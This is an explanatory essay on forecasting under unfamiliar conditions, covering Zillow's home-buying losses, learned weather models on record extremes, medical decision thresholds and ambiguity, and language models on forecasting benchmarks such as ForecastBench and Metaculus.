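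In October 2021 Zillow stopped making new offers on homes, citing a shortage of labour, and on 2 November it closed its home-buying unit. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the unit bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. In its results for the quarter, Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. RISMedia (2021) reports that about 8,200 were already under contract.

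The $304 million comes to roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for some $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. On these figures, it had overpaid by about 8 per cent.

A model that is right on average can still produce such losses, because homeowners choose which offers to accept. Suppose there are 300 homes, each worth $400,000. The model values a third of them correctly, a third $20,000 too low and a third $20,000 too high. For simplicity, the company offers exactly what the model predicts and has no other costs.

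| Offer | Homes | Owners who accept | Homes bought | Company's result per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 | gains $20,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 | breaks even |
| $420,000 | 100 | 90% | 90 | loses $20,000 |

The model's average error over the 300 homes is zero, but the company loses an average of about $10,700 on each of the 150 it buys. Economists call this adverse selection. The company's own offers create a distribution shift, since the homes it buys are no longer a fair sample of the homes it tested the model on. This can happen even if owners are no better at forecasting than the company, as long as they know something about their own house that the model's inputs leave out, or have a second offer to compare.

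### Was the model to blame?

There are signs that Zillow overpaid for homes from the start, although its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. If disappointing prices had been the only problem, Zillow would have paid the going rate and lost money afterwards. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America report on more than 300 of the company's homes. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied that the homes had gained 27 per cent a year since their last sale, in a market that had averaged 6 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 6 per cent is a five-year average and Austin's market had been especially hot during the pandemic, but only a very steep boom would close it entirely.

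Managers may have raised the offers on purpose. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow adjusted its algorithms to offer more as prices soared. Press accounts also alleged that managers limited the pricing staff's power to correct offers. If both reports are right, the company weakened a check on its model when it most needed one, and a more accurate model would have prevented only part of the loss.

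Raising offers also makes adverse selection more expensive. If the company in the table adds $20,000 to every offer, and 98 per cent of owners accept when the offer is $40,000 too high, it buys 238 homes instead of 150, but its average loss rises to about $24,000. Zillow's reported losses combine the forecasting errors, the owners' choices and any deliberate increases, so nobody can tell from them how much each contributed. The delay before resale made all three harder to notice, because Zillow had bought three homes for every one it sold and did not yet know how most of its recent decisions had turned out.

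### Forecasting a storm stronger than any in the records

Weather forecasting is a fairer test of learned models under new conditions, because forecasters check their predictions every day and nobody can refuse a forecast. Forecasters can also compare learned models with physics-based ones, which do not depend on past cases in the same way. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into small cells and solve the equations for how air moves between them. A learned weather model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six or twelve hours later, then repeats this with its own output. Developers usually train it on the years from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather.

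Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created an unfamiliar case for FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They removed from its training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. A second version lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, and a third had all the data. The team tested all three versions on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

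The three versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones. But the version trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When the team started it from a storm already past the limit, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, nearly all forecasts from the other two versions reached Category 5, while the version trained without strong storms predicted a moderate Category 3. Nothing in its output indicated that these forecasts were wrong.

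In another part of the experiment, the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. FourCastNet still forecast many Category 5 storms in that ocean quite well, apparently because it had trained on strong storms from elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics did not help, because different forces drive them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues mention that another learned model predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that case, in which the event was new to the region but similar ones had happened elsewhere.

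FourCastNet, an older model, seems to have fitted patterns without the physics behind them. In a real cyclone, the wind speed at each distance from the centre closely matches the pressure. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this relationship even when the model had all the data.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on events beyond their training data without removing any of that data. For each grid square of the world's land and each calendar month, they identified the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017, then every case in 2020 that exceeded them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave counts many times because it covers many squares.

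Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days, the learned models were better at forecasting wind, and two of the three were better at temperature. But HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every range. The learned models' errors grew nearly in proportion to how far a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old maximum. The team thinks HRES probably did better on records because physical equations still hold at temperatures nobody has measured before.

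Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison was unfair. Developers trained each of those learned models to give a single number that minimises the squared error, so its best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 70 per cent chance of 30°C and a 30 per cent chance of 40°C, the model forecasts 33°C. It will never forecast 40°C in that situation, whereas a single run of a physics-based model might do so three times in ten.

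This explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors on record days. On days that reach 40°C, a forecast of 33°C has a squared error of 49. A physics run that was a random pick from the possible outcomes would be 10 degrees too low on seven of every ten such days, so its average squared error would be 70, higher than the learned models' 49. Since HRES beat the learned models on record days, it must either have had better information about those days or have tended to forecast higher temperatures in general. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models only on cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a record, which guards against favouring a model that forecasts records too often, and HRES still did better.

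Wessel and colleagues then compared sets of forecasts from learned and physics-based models. Weather services usually run about 50 slightly different forecasts and use the spread to estimate probabilities, and newer learned models can do this too. The table compares two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat records in 2022 against the European Centre's physics-based set, which appears with and without a standard statistical correction.

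| | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Improvement in Brier score over the physics set, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics set | 39–45% | – |
| Physics set, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The learned models are clearly better here, although a simple correction fitted to past errors removes most of the physics set's complete misses. The result also depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's starting analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for the year. ERA5 contained 622,799, and the two had only 317,268 in common. Judged by ERA5, the learned models lost much of their lead, and on some measures the physics set beat them. To resolve this, the researchers checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned models were ahead again, with Brier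 scores for records 7 to 19 per cent better, but about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in their sets.

These results conflict less than the two papers' titles suggest. A temperature that breaks London's July record would be unremarkable in Baghdad, so a learned model's training data can include plenty of similar weather. In Sun's experiment, the training data had none of the strongest storms from anywhere in the world. Wessel and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out failures of that kind, and they studied only one year and one variable. The best learned models now seem to handle local heat records at least as well as physics-based models do, but it is still unknown how they would handle weather that has never occurred anywhere.

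### Cyclones since 2025

Newer tests on cyclones had similar results. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) predicted the location of storms better than the European Centre's physics-based set for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But WeatherNext 2 and another learned model, GenCast, underestimated the storms' peak winds, while the physics-based set came closer. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, one of the models in Zhang's study, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

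More data on extremes can correct some of this. ERA5 is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds, so a model trained only on it learns to forecast weak ones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training of a Google DeepMind model. Five days ahead, its average error in position was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre's set of forecasts. Its wind forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American physics-based model. At longer ranges, the US National Hurricane Center's average of several conventional models still forecast wind speed better. Most of the team work for Google, though some work for the Hurricane Center.

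### Whether experts do better

The hurricane centre's forecasters issue an official forecast every six hours after looking at the available models. In 2025 these included learned models for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks that year beat nearly every model, but that DeepMind's was slightly better up to three days ahead. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind also beat the official forecasts of wind speed at most ranges. The National Weather Service tells the public that the official forecast is more accurate over many storms than any individual model, but this was not quite true in 2025 by the centre's own figures. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that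 DeepMind was again ahead of the official track forecasts in the season to 6 September.

The forecasters did better than the models where the weather was most unusual. Models often miss rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts predicted these cases better than the model guidance did. The cases were still difficult for forecasters. The Atlantic had unusually many of them in 2025, and the errors in the official forecasts of wind speed were larger than their average over the previous five years.

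People who trust experts under new conditions usually argue that someone who knows what causes a pattern can work out when it will stop. The doctors who caught the asthma error did not need records of asthma patients sent home with pneumonia, because they knew that intensive care had been helping such patients. But a physics-based weather model also contains causal knowledge, in the form of equations. Its success in predicting record-breaking weather in Zhang's study is evidence for using causal knowledge, but weak evidence of how well people extrapolate in their heads. Nobody has equations of that quality for housing.

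Intuition may not extrapolate well to new situations. Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition only after long practice, which nobody has had in a new situation. The worse bail judges in Angelova's study overreacted to rare violent crimes. Professional forecasters also did badly in the pandemic housing market. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, says in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that economists and analysts had learned that "COVID broke our models".

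Causal knowledge may be more useful in designing the system than in overruling it case by case. People who trade in used cars know to worry when an owner accepts an offer at once. Zillow could have applied that knowledge to every house by testing its forecasts only on homes whose owners had accepted its offers, or by lowering all its offers and buying fewer homes. A weather service can apply causal knowledge by running a physics-based model alongside a learned one, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. FourCastNet's output did not show that Hurricane Lee was outside the range of its training data, but a forecaster looking at both models' predictions would have seen that they differed.

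## Prudence under uncertainty

A forecaster who sees two weather models disagree about a hurricane still has to decide whether to tell people to leave. Critics of learned models say that such decisions require prudence and that models lack it. This criticism is fairly weak if prudence means caution about serious mistakes, which is largely a matter of arithmetic, but stronger if it means practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires.

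### Practical wisdom and caution

The idea of practical wisdom comes from Aristotle, who called it *phronesis*. *Discovering clinical phronesis* (Boudreau, Wykretowicz et al., 2024) describes it as a capacity to move between general rules and the particulars of a situation. Someone who has it can judge what is at stake, what would count as a good outcome, and how to bring that outcome about.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe give the example of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. She had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. The minimum term was two years, but Forer gave him less than half of that and let him out to work during the day. He later found a new job. The prosecution appealed, a higher court ordered the minimum, and Forer resigned. One good result, however appealing,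 doesn't show how often such departures from a rule succeed, and the bail judges in Angelova's study presumably also thought they were responding to the particular defendant.

Philosophers have two main arguments that no formula can replace this kind of judgement. The first, which goes back to Kant, is that applying a rule takes judgement that the rule itself cannot supply. Doctors who follow a rule to treat frail patients gently must still decide who is frail. A second rule could define frailty, but somebody would have to judge whether the definition fits a particular patient. The argument works against written rules but less well against learned models, which need no definition of frailty if they are trained on records of thousands of patients whom doctors have called frail.

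The other argument is about aims. A formula needs a list of possible outcomes and a value for each, and practical wisdom includes working out what belongs on the list. A dying patient may realise only while talking to her doctor that she cares most about being awake for her daughter's visit. A developer could try to train a model on past decisions of this sort, but someone would first have to judge which of them were wise, and recorded outcomes can't settle that. This argument is harder to answer because any target can omit payoffs that matter.

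There is little evidence about how much practical wisdom improves decisions. Boudreau and colleagues analysed interviews with eleven physicians whom their peers respected. The physicians talked about gut feelings, knowing their own limits, and not interrupting patients too soon. The interviews describe how these doctors understand their work, but the researchers did not compare the doctors' decisions with anyone else's.

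Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, divide practical wisdom into components that people can have to different degrees, mainly broad knowledge and an awareness of one's own limits. They want engineers to build as much of this as possible into machines and to train users in the rest. Their opening example is the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software tried several times to classify her, but never identified her as a pedestrian and never tried to avoid her. Careful drivers brake for an object they can't identify because they know that hitting it might be terrible, and engineers can at least write that rule into the software.

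### How high a risk justifies acting

A doctor can set a threshold for treatment in the same way as the bank did for card payments. Suppose that failing to treat an ill patient costs 20, in whatever units we use for harm, and that treating a healthy one costs 1. If *p* is the probability of illness, treatment is better when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent

In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed event. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the medical use of such thresholds to papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980.

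A doctor who treats patients at a 5 per cent risk will treat 19 healthy people for every ill one, and given these harms she is right to do so. We can also use the formula to work out what a guideline assumes. Manski (2017), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, cites an American guideline that recommended more aggressive care for women whose predicted risk of breast cancer over five years was above 1.7 per cent. By the formula, that threshold implies that a missed case is about 58 times as bad as needless treatment. Some women would agree, and others would mind the side effects more. A doctor can ask each patient how she weighs the two and adjust the threshold, which is one way to combine practical wisdom with a calculation.

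The threshold is right only if the probabilities are accurate. Dominitz and Manski study models of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a risk that rises in steps. More data will not correct such a model, because the fitted line still misstates the risk for some groups and puts them on the wrong side of the threshold. In their computations the possible harm was large, but it was often close to zero when they assumed that risk never falls as the input rises and chose a threshold to suit the flawed model. A hospital that knows its model understates moderate risks might therefore do better with a threshold below 4.8 per cent.

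### What another test is worth

A patient with a 4 per cent risk falls below the treatment threshold, since the expected loss is 0.80 if he is left untreated and 0.96 if he is treated. But the 4 per cent may be an average of two possibilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that his true risk is 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it is 11 per cent. A further test would show which is true.

| What the doctor knows | Better choice | Expected cost |
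|---|---|---|
| Only the average risk, 4% | Do not treat | 20 × 0.04 = 0.80 |
| The test shows a risk of 1% | Do not treat | 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| The test shows a risk of 11% | Treat | 1 × 0.89 = 0.89 |

With the test, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.89, or about 0.41. The test is therefore worth up to 0.39, and the doctor should order it if its price, discomfort and delay add up to less than that. If the patient's risk is known to be exactly 4 per cent, the test is worth nothing.

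A well-calibrated model could give both patients the same score of 4 per cent. The critics are right that a single probability is not enough for a prudent decision, since the doctor can't tell from it whether finding out more would help. But feeling unsure is not enough reason to test. If the patient's true risk were equally likely to be 3.5 or 4.5 per cent, both values would be below the threshold, so no test result could change the decision.

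Waiting is also a kind of test, but it delays the decision. A doctor who keeps a patient for two hours to see whether his temperature rises is roughly weighing the value of that information against the risk of delay.

The calculation requires knowing how patients would do after each combination of test and treatment, and hospital records may not contain this information. Manski considers a common practice in which doctors treat aggressively only after a positive test. Records from this practice don't show how patients with positive results would have done if doctors had monitored them instead, or how untested patients would have done if doctors had treated them aggressively.

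### When the probability is only partly known

The doctor in the example knew that the chances were 70 and 30 per cent, but often the data narrow a risk only to a range, however many patients they cover. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) follows Manski in calling a choice based on such a range a decision under ambiguity.

When a doctor knows something about a patient that the model doesn't, the model's estimate may only narrow that patient's risk to a range. For example, the risk calculator behind some breast cancer guidelines counts how many of a woman's closest female relatives have had the disease, but ignores how many such relatives she has. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients an average risk of 4 per cent, and half of them have a trait that only the doctor can see. The risk for patients with the trait is 8 per cent if all the illness occurs in that half and zero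 if none does. Without further evidence, the doctor knows only that their risk lies somewhere in that range.

Manski compares several ways of choosing in this situation. Someone willing to put a probability on each value in the range can use the average. The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Leaving the patient untreated could lead to a loss as high as 1.60, and treating her to a loss of at most 1.00, so the maximin choice is to treat her.

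Minimax regret instead compares each action with what would have been best had the doctor known the true risk. At 8 per cent, the loss is 1.60 without treatment and 0.92 with it, so the regret from not treating is 0.68. At zero risk, treatment brings a loss of 1.00 and no benefit, so the regret from treating is 1.00. Not treating therefore minimises the maximum regret. Manski shows that if treatment prevents the disease, maximin amounts to acting on the highest possible risk, and minimax regret to acting on the midpoint of the range. He doesn't think either rule is uniquely correct. Asking a model or a doctor to "be cautious" doesn't specify which rule to follow.

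If the doctor is confident that the trait does not lower the risk, the range shrinks to between 4 and 8 per cent, with a midpoint of 6, and she would treat under either rule. She has changed the decision without claiming to know the exact risk. Manski does something similar with life expectancy. American records put the life expectancy of white men aged 50 at 29.7 more years, but the records alone only place the average for those with high blood pressure between 15.6 and 42.0. He assumes that high blood pressure does not lengthen life, and that Black men live up to 2.5 years less than white men with the same blood pressure status. These assumptions narrow the range to between 16.3 and 25.4 years.

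Manski suggests that formalising clinical judgement in this way may improve on both the model alone and the doctor's unaided opinion. The suggestion is attractive because a colleague can check an assumption more easily than a hunch. Any improvement still depends on the assumption being true. The worse bail judges, for example, acted as if having no telephone number were a strong sign of danger, and that assumption would still have been wrong if they had written it down as a range.

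When there are many patients, caution may mean giving them different treatments. Suppose an old drug cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent. Under maximin, doctors keep using the old drug. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that under minimax regret, they divide the patients between the two drugs if they can. The share who get the new drug is its largest possible gain divided by the sum of its largest possible gain and largest possible loss, here 30/(30 + 20), or 60 per cent. Whichever drug is better, the cure rate is then at most 12 percentage points below what it would be if every patient got the better drug. If the doctors assign the drugs at random, they will also learn which one works better.

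A model with a fixed threshold recommends the same treatment for everybody with the same inputs, so it cannot hedge by varying treatment among similar patients. Medical guidelines also tend to discourage such variation. Manski thinks some variation may be worth having while nobody knows which treatment is better, although he doubts that American doctors would randomise outside a trial.

### Models that decline to answer

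A developer can let a model abstain, so that it passes a hard case to a person instead of making a recommendation. Suppose that referring a patient to a specialist costs 0.5, including the specialist's time and the mistakes she will make. With the earlier costs, leaving a patient untreated is cheaper than a referral if the risk is below 2.5 per cent, and treating is cheaper if it is above 50 per cent. The model should refer everyone in between. (Choosing cases according to a particular expert's strengths is a further problem.)

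This rule catches cases in which the model's probability is middling, but misses those in which the model is confidently wrong, as FourCastNet was about Hurricane Lee. It would also refer the patient whose risk is exactly 4 per cent, even if the specialist had nothing to add.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being good. Suppose a company has a model of house prices and 99 recent sales that it did not use in training. It lists the model's errors on those sales from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is £30,000, the company predicts that the next house will sell for within £30,000 of the model's figure. If the next house is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90 per cent chance that its error is no larger than £30,000 and the range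 contains the true price. A poor model gives wider ranges with the same guarantee.

The same method works for diagnosis. The model then gives a set containing "infected", "not infected" or both, and giving both amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Because of adverse selection, a company like Zillow could have had price ranges that were right for 90 per cent of the homes it valued but far fewer of the homes it bought.

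Even without a shift, the 90 per cent is an average over all cases. If the ranges contain the true value for 95 per cent of ordinary patients, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 45 per cent of the rest, the average is still 90 per cent. The ranges could therefore miss the true value for more than half of patients with rare conditions, the cases where a doctor would most want a warning. The method also does not weight errors by the harm they do. A hospital that cares twenty times as much about missed infections as about other errors has to add that weighting separately.

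### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case optimisation applies the maximin rule to larger problems, such as routing ambulances or stocking shops. The planner lists every state of the world consistent with the data and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result. The resulting plan can be too cautious, because the list often includes states that anyone who knew the business would dismiss.

In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) works out how much such knowledge could add. He imagines a shop with four products that bring in $2, $10, $31 and $40. When it stocked the $10 and $31 products, half the customers bought each, for an average of $20.50. When it stocked the $2, $31 and $40 products, half bought the $2 product and half bought the $40 one, for an average of $21. Head office is considering stocking the $10, $31 and $40 products together. This might earn only $20.50, given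 the sales records, so a planner who guards against the worst case keeps the selection that earns $21.

The new selection earns $20.50 only if half the customers would choose the $10 product from it and the other half the $31 one. But in that case the shop could have earned $35.50 by stocking just the $31 and $40 products, and a manager who talks to customers every day would probably have noticed that. If head office believes the manager's best selection is within 30 per cent of the best possible, it can rule this case out, and the new selection earns at least $22.10, a gain of about 5 per cent. If it believes the manager is within 20 per cent, the guaranteed gain is about 10 per cent. If head office is wrong about the manager, it loses at most 2.4 per cent.

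Sturt also proves, for a broad class of problems, a limit on how much this kind of belief can add. In this example, the company can guarantee $21 if it chooses before learning its customers' tastes. If it could choose after learning them, it would earn about $23.88 under the least favourable tastes. The belief can add no more than the difference between these two amounts, so it adds nothing when they are equal. The theorem gives the most that an expert's good record could be worth, but it doesn't measure any real expert. Sturt notes that a manager might have been trying to raise market share instead of revenue, which would make the belief false.

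### Whether doctors are prudent

Formulas for caution would matter less if experienced people were already cautious when they needed to be. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) tested this in *Diagnosing Physician Error* by studying how emergency doctors decide whether to test patients for a heart attack. The symptoms can be as slight as nausea or a mild squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux also causes. In the definitive test, catheterisation, doctors pass an instrument into the arteries of the heart. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and occasionally causes a stroke or kidney failure. Some patients first have a cheaper stress test, in which doctors monitor the heart while it works harder.

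The study covered 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then examined patients whose records they had not used in training. On average, testing seemed worthwhile, at $89,714 for each year of life saved. But for the 20 per cent of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the cost was $1,352,466, compared with $46,017 for the 20 per cent with the highest. About 62 per cent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

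The doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Of patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients, only 38 per cent had a test. This alone doesn't prove a mistake, because of selective labels and because the doctors had information that the model lacked. When the researchers added electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to the model, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had had an electrocardiogram, so the doctors had evidently been making good use of the tracings.

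Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death in that period is above 2 per cent. Among untested patients in the two highest of ten risk groups, the rate of these outcomes was 8.3 per cent. If doctors had recognised the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an electrocardiogram, the rate was still 4.3 per cent.

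The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some triage teams' patients were tested more often than others', and which team a patient met depended largely on arrival time. Across all patients, arriving during a shift with more testing made no detectable difference to survival. Among those at highest risk, it lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. These estimates assume that the shifts differed in no other way that affected survival. The number of missing tests is also very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 16 per cent to almost 100 per cent of the number doctors ordered. Still, the researchers found both errors again in national Medicare records, which contain less detail about each patient.

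Too much caution could explain the wasted tests, since a cautious doctor tests patients at lower risk, and so could being paid for each test. Neither explains why the same hospital failed to test patients in much greater danger. More likely, the doctors misjudged who was at risk. They gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain, and the model that best predicted whom they tested had only 49 variables, while the best comparable model of actual risk had 224. Their judgements seem to have been too simple, whereas Dawes and colleagues had argued that experts' judgements are too complex.

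Doctors may have ordered some of the wasted tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) notes that missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim. That gives doctors a motive, but the study did not separate fear of lawsuits from fees or misjudgement. In the threshold formula, a doctor who includes a possible lawsuit in the cost of a missed case might raise that cost from 20 to 50. She would then act at a risk of 2 per cent instead of 4.8.

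Defensiveness is hard to tell from conscientiousness in a single case. A kidney specialist in Boudreau and colleagues' study of admired physicians attributed his or her attention to detail to a "fear of missing something and doing something wrong". Defensiveness can also discourage doctors from using their own judgement. Manski points out that following a guideline can help a doctor's defence in a malpractice claim, so she has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong for her patient.

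A hospital might try to reduce waste by rewarding doctors who order fewer tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that this could do harm, because the shifts that tested less gave fewer tests to high-risk patients as well as to low-risk ones.

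## Language models and written context

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model of heart attack risk, the bail scores and the sepsis alarms all worked from fixed lists of inputs, so a fact that was not on the list could not affect the prediction. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works from ordinary text. It can use a doctor's notes, a referral letter or the day's news, and developers can connect it to a search engine to find more. Some of the context that critics found missing was missing only because earlier models could not take ordinary text as input.

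### What the model reads and what it learns

In the Stanford trial of genetic testing, the model and the haematologists sometimes disagreed because an earlier test result was in free text, which the model could not use. A language model could have read that result, and it could also find a blood thinner mentioned in a family doctor's letter. But it could not use a result held in another hospital's system, or a patient's wince as she sat down, unless someone had written it in the notes.

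Notes also contain doctors' opinions. If a doctor writes "possible sepsis, starting antibiotics", any model that reads the note will predict sepsis well because the doctor already suspects it, which is also why the first version of Epic's model did. A fair comparison of predictions from notes and from structured data therefore has to leave out everything written after the doctor first suspected the illness.

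A language model's training differs from that of a hospital's risk model too. In the first stage, the model goes through an enormous quantity of text and predicts each word from the words before it. If it gave the word that actually came next a probability *p*, the penalty is

penalty = −log *p*

The model's penalty is 0.69 for a word to which it gave a 50 per cent chance, and 2.30 for one to which it gave 10 per cent. Recht's derivation applies here as well, so the best prediction is how often each word follows in text of that kind. After "the patient has a cough, so I prescribed", the best prediction is whatever doctors usually write, which may be an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need. In later stages, developers adjust the model so that its answers please human raters or pass automatic checks, such as reaching the right answer to a maths problem. These ratings and checks do not normally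 measure whether a patient got better.

This kind of training has one advantage over fitting a model to a single hospital's records. Because the pneumonia model was trained only on such records, it learned that asthma was protective. A language model's training text also includes textbooks that describe asthma as a danger. But the language model has not been fitted to a particular target, so the person who writes its instructions has to explain what the decision is for.

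### Forecasting world events

Questions about future events are a good test of a language model because it cannot have memorised answers that do not exist yet. The human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record on such questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters. Half of its questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

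Superforecasters still beat every model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025). By July 2026 their lead had mostly gone. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and combines the forecasts of several language models.

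The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

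Live competitions avoid that problem. On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the seasonal cup run by the forecasting website Metaculus, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The hundreds of entrants did not necessarily include the world's best human forecasters.

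Metaculus also runs tournaments in which bots compete against ten professional forecasters it selects, and it hides the professionals' predictions so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against these professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals clearly ahead? |
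|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The last two results are compatible with a small lead for either side. In spring the teams shared only 99 questions, and the bots' true average could plausibly have been between −4.9 and 2.4, according to Metaculus. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

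Access to news can't explain the whole improvement. Metaculus enters its own bots, gives them several paragraphs of news with each question, and has kept their instructions much the same since 2024. The bots of early 2025 had this news and still lost heavily. Newer models seem to make better use of what they read.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that he has changed his mind about what people contribute. He still thinks language models lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now believes forecasters often use this feel as a substitute for research they have no time to do, and that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

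### Other people's forecasts as context

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If a contract pays a dollar when the event happens, a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of about 36 per cent. That price combines the views of everyone who has traded, so an entrant could do quite well by copying it.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forum with its code, works out how well. ForecastBench turns its Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

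index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores about 50.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

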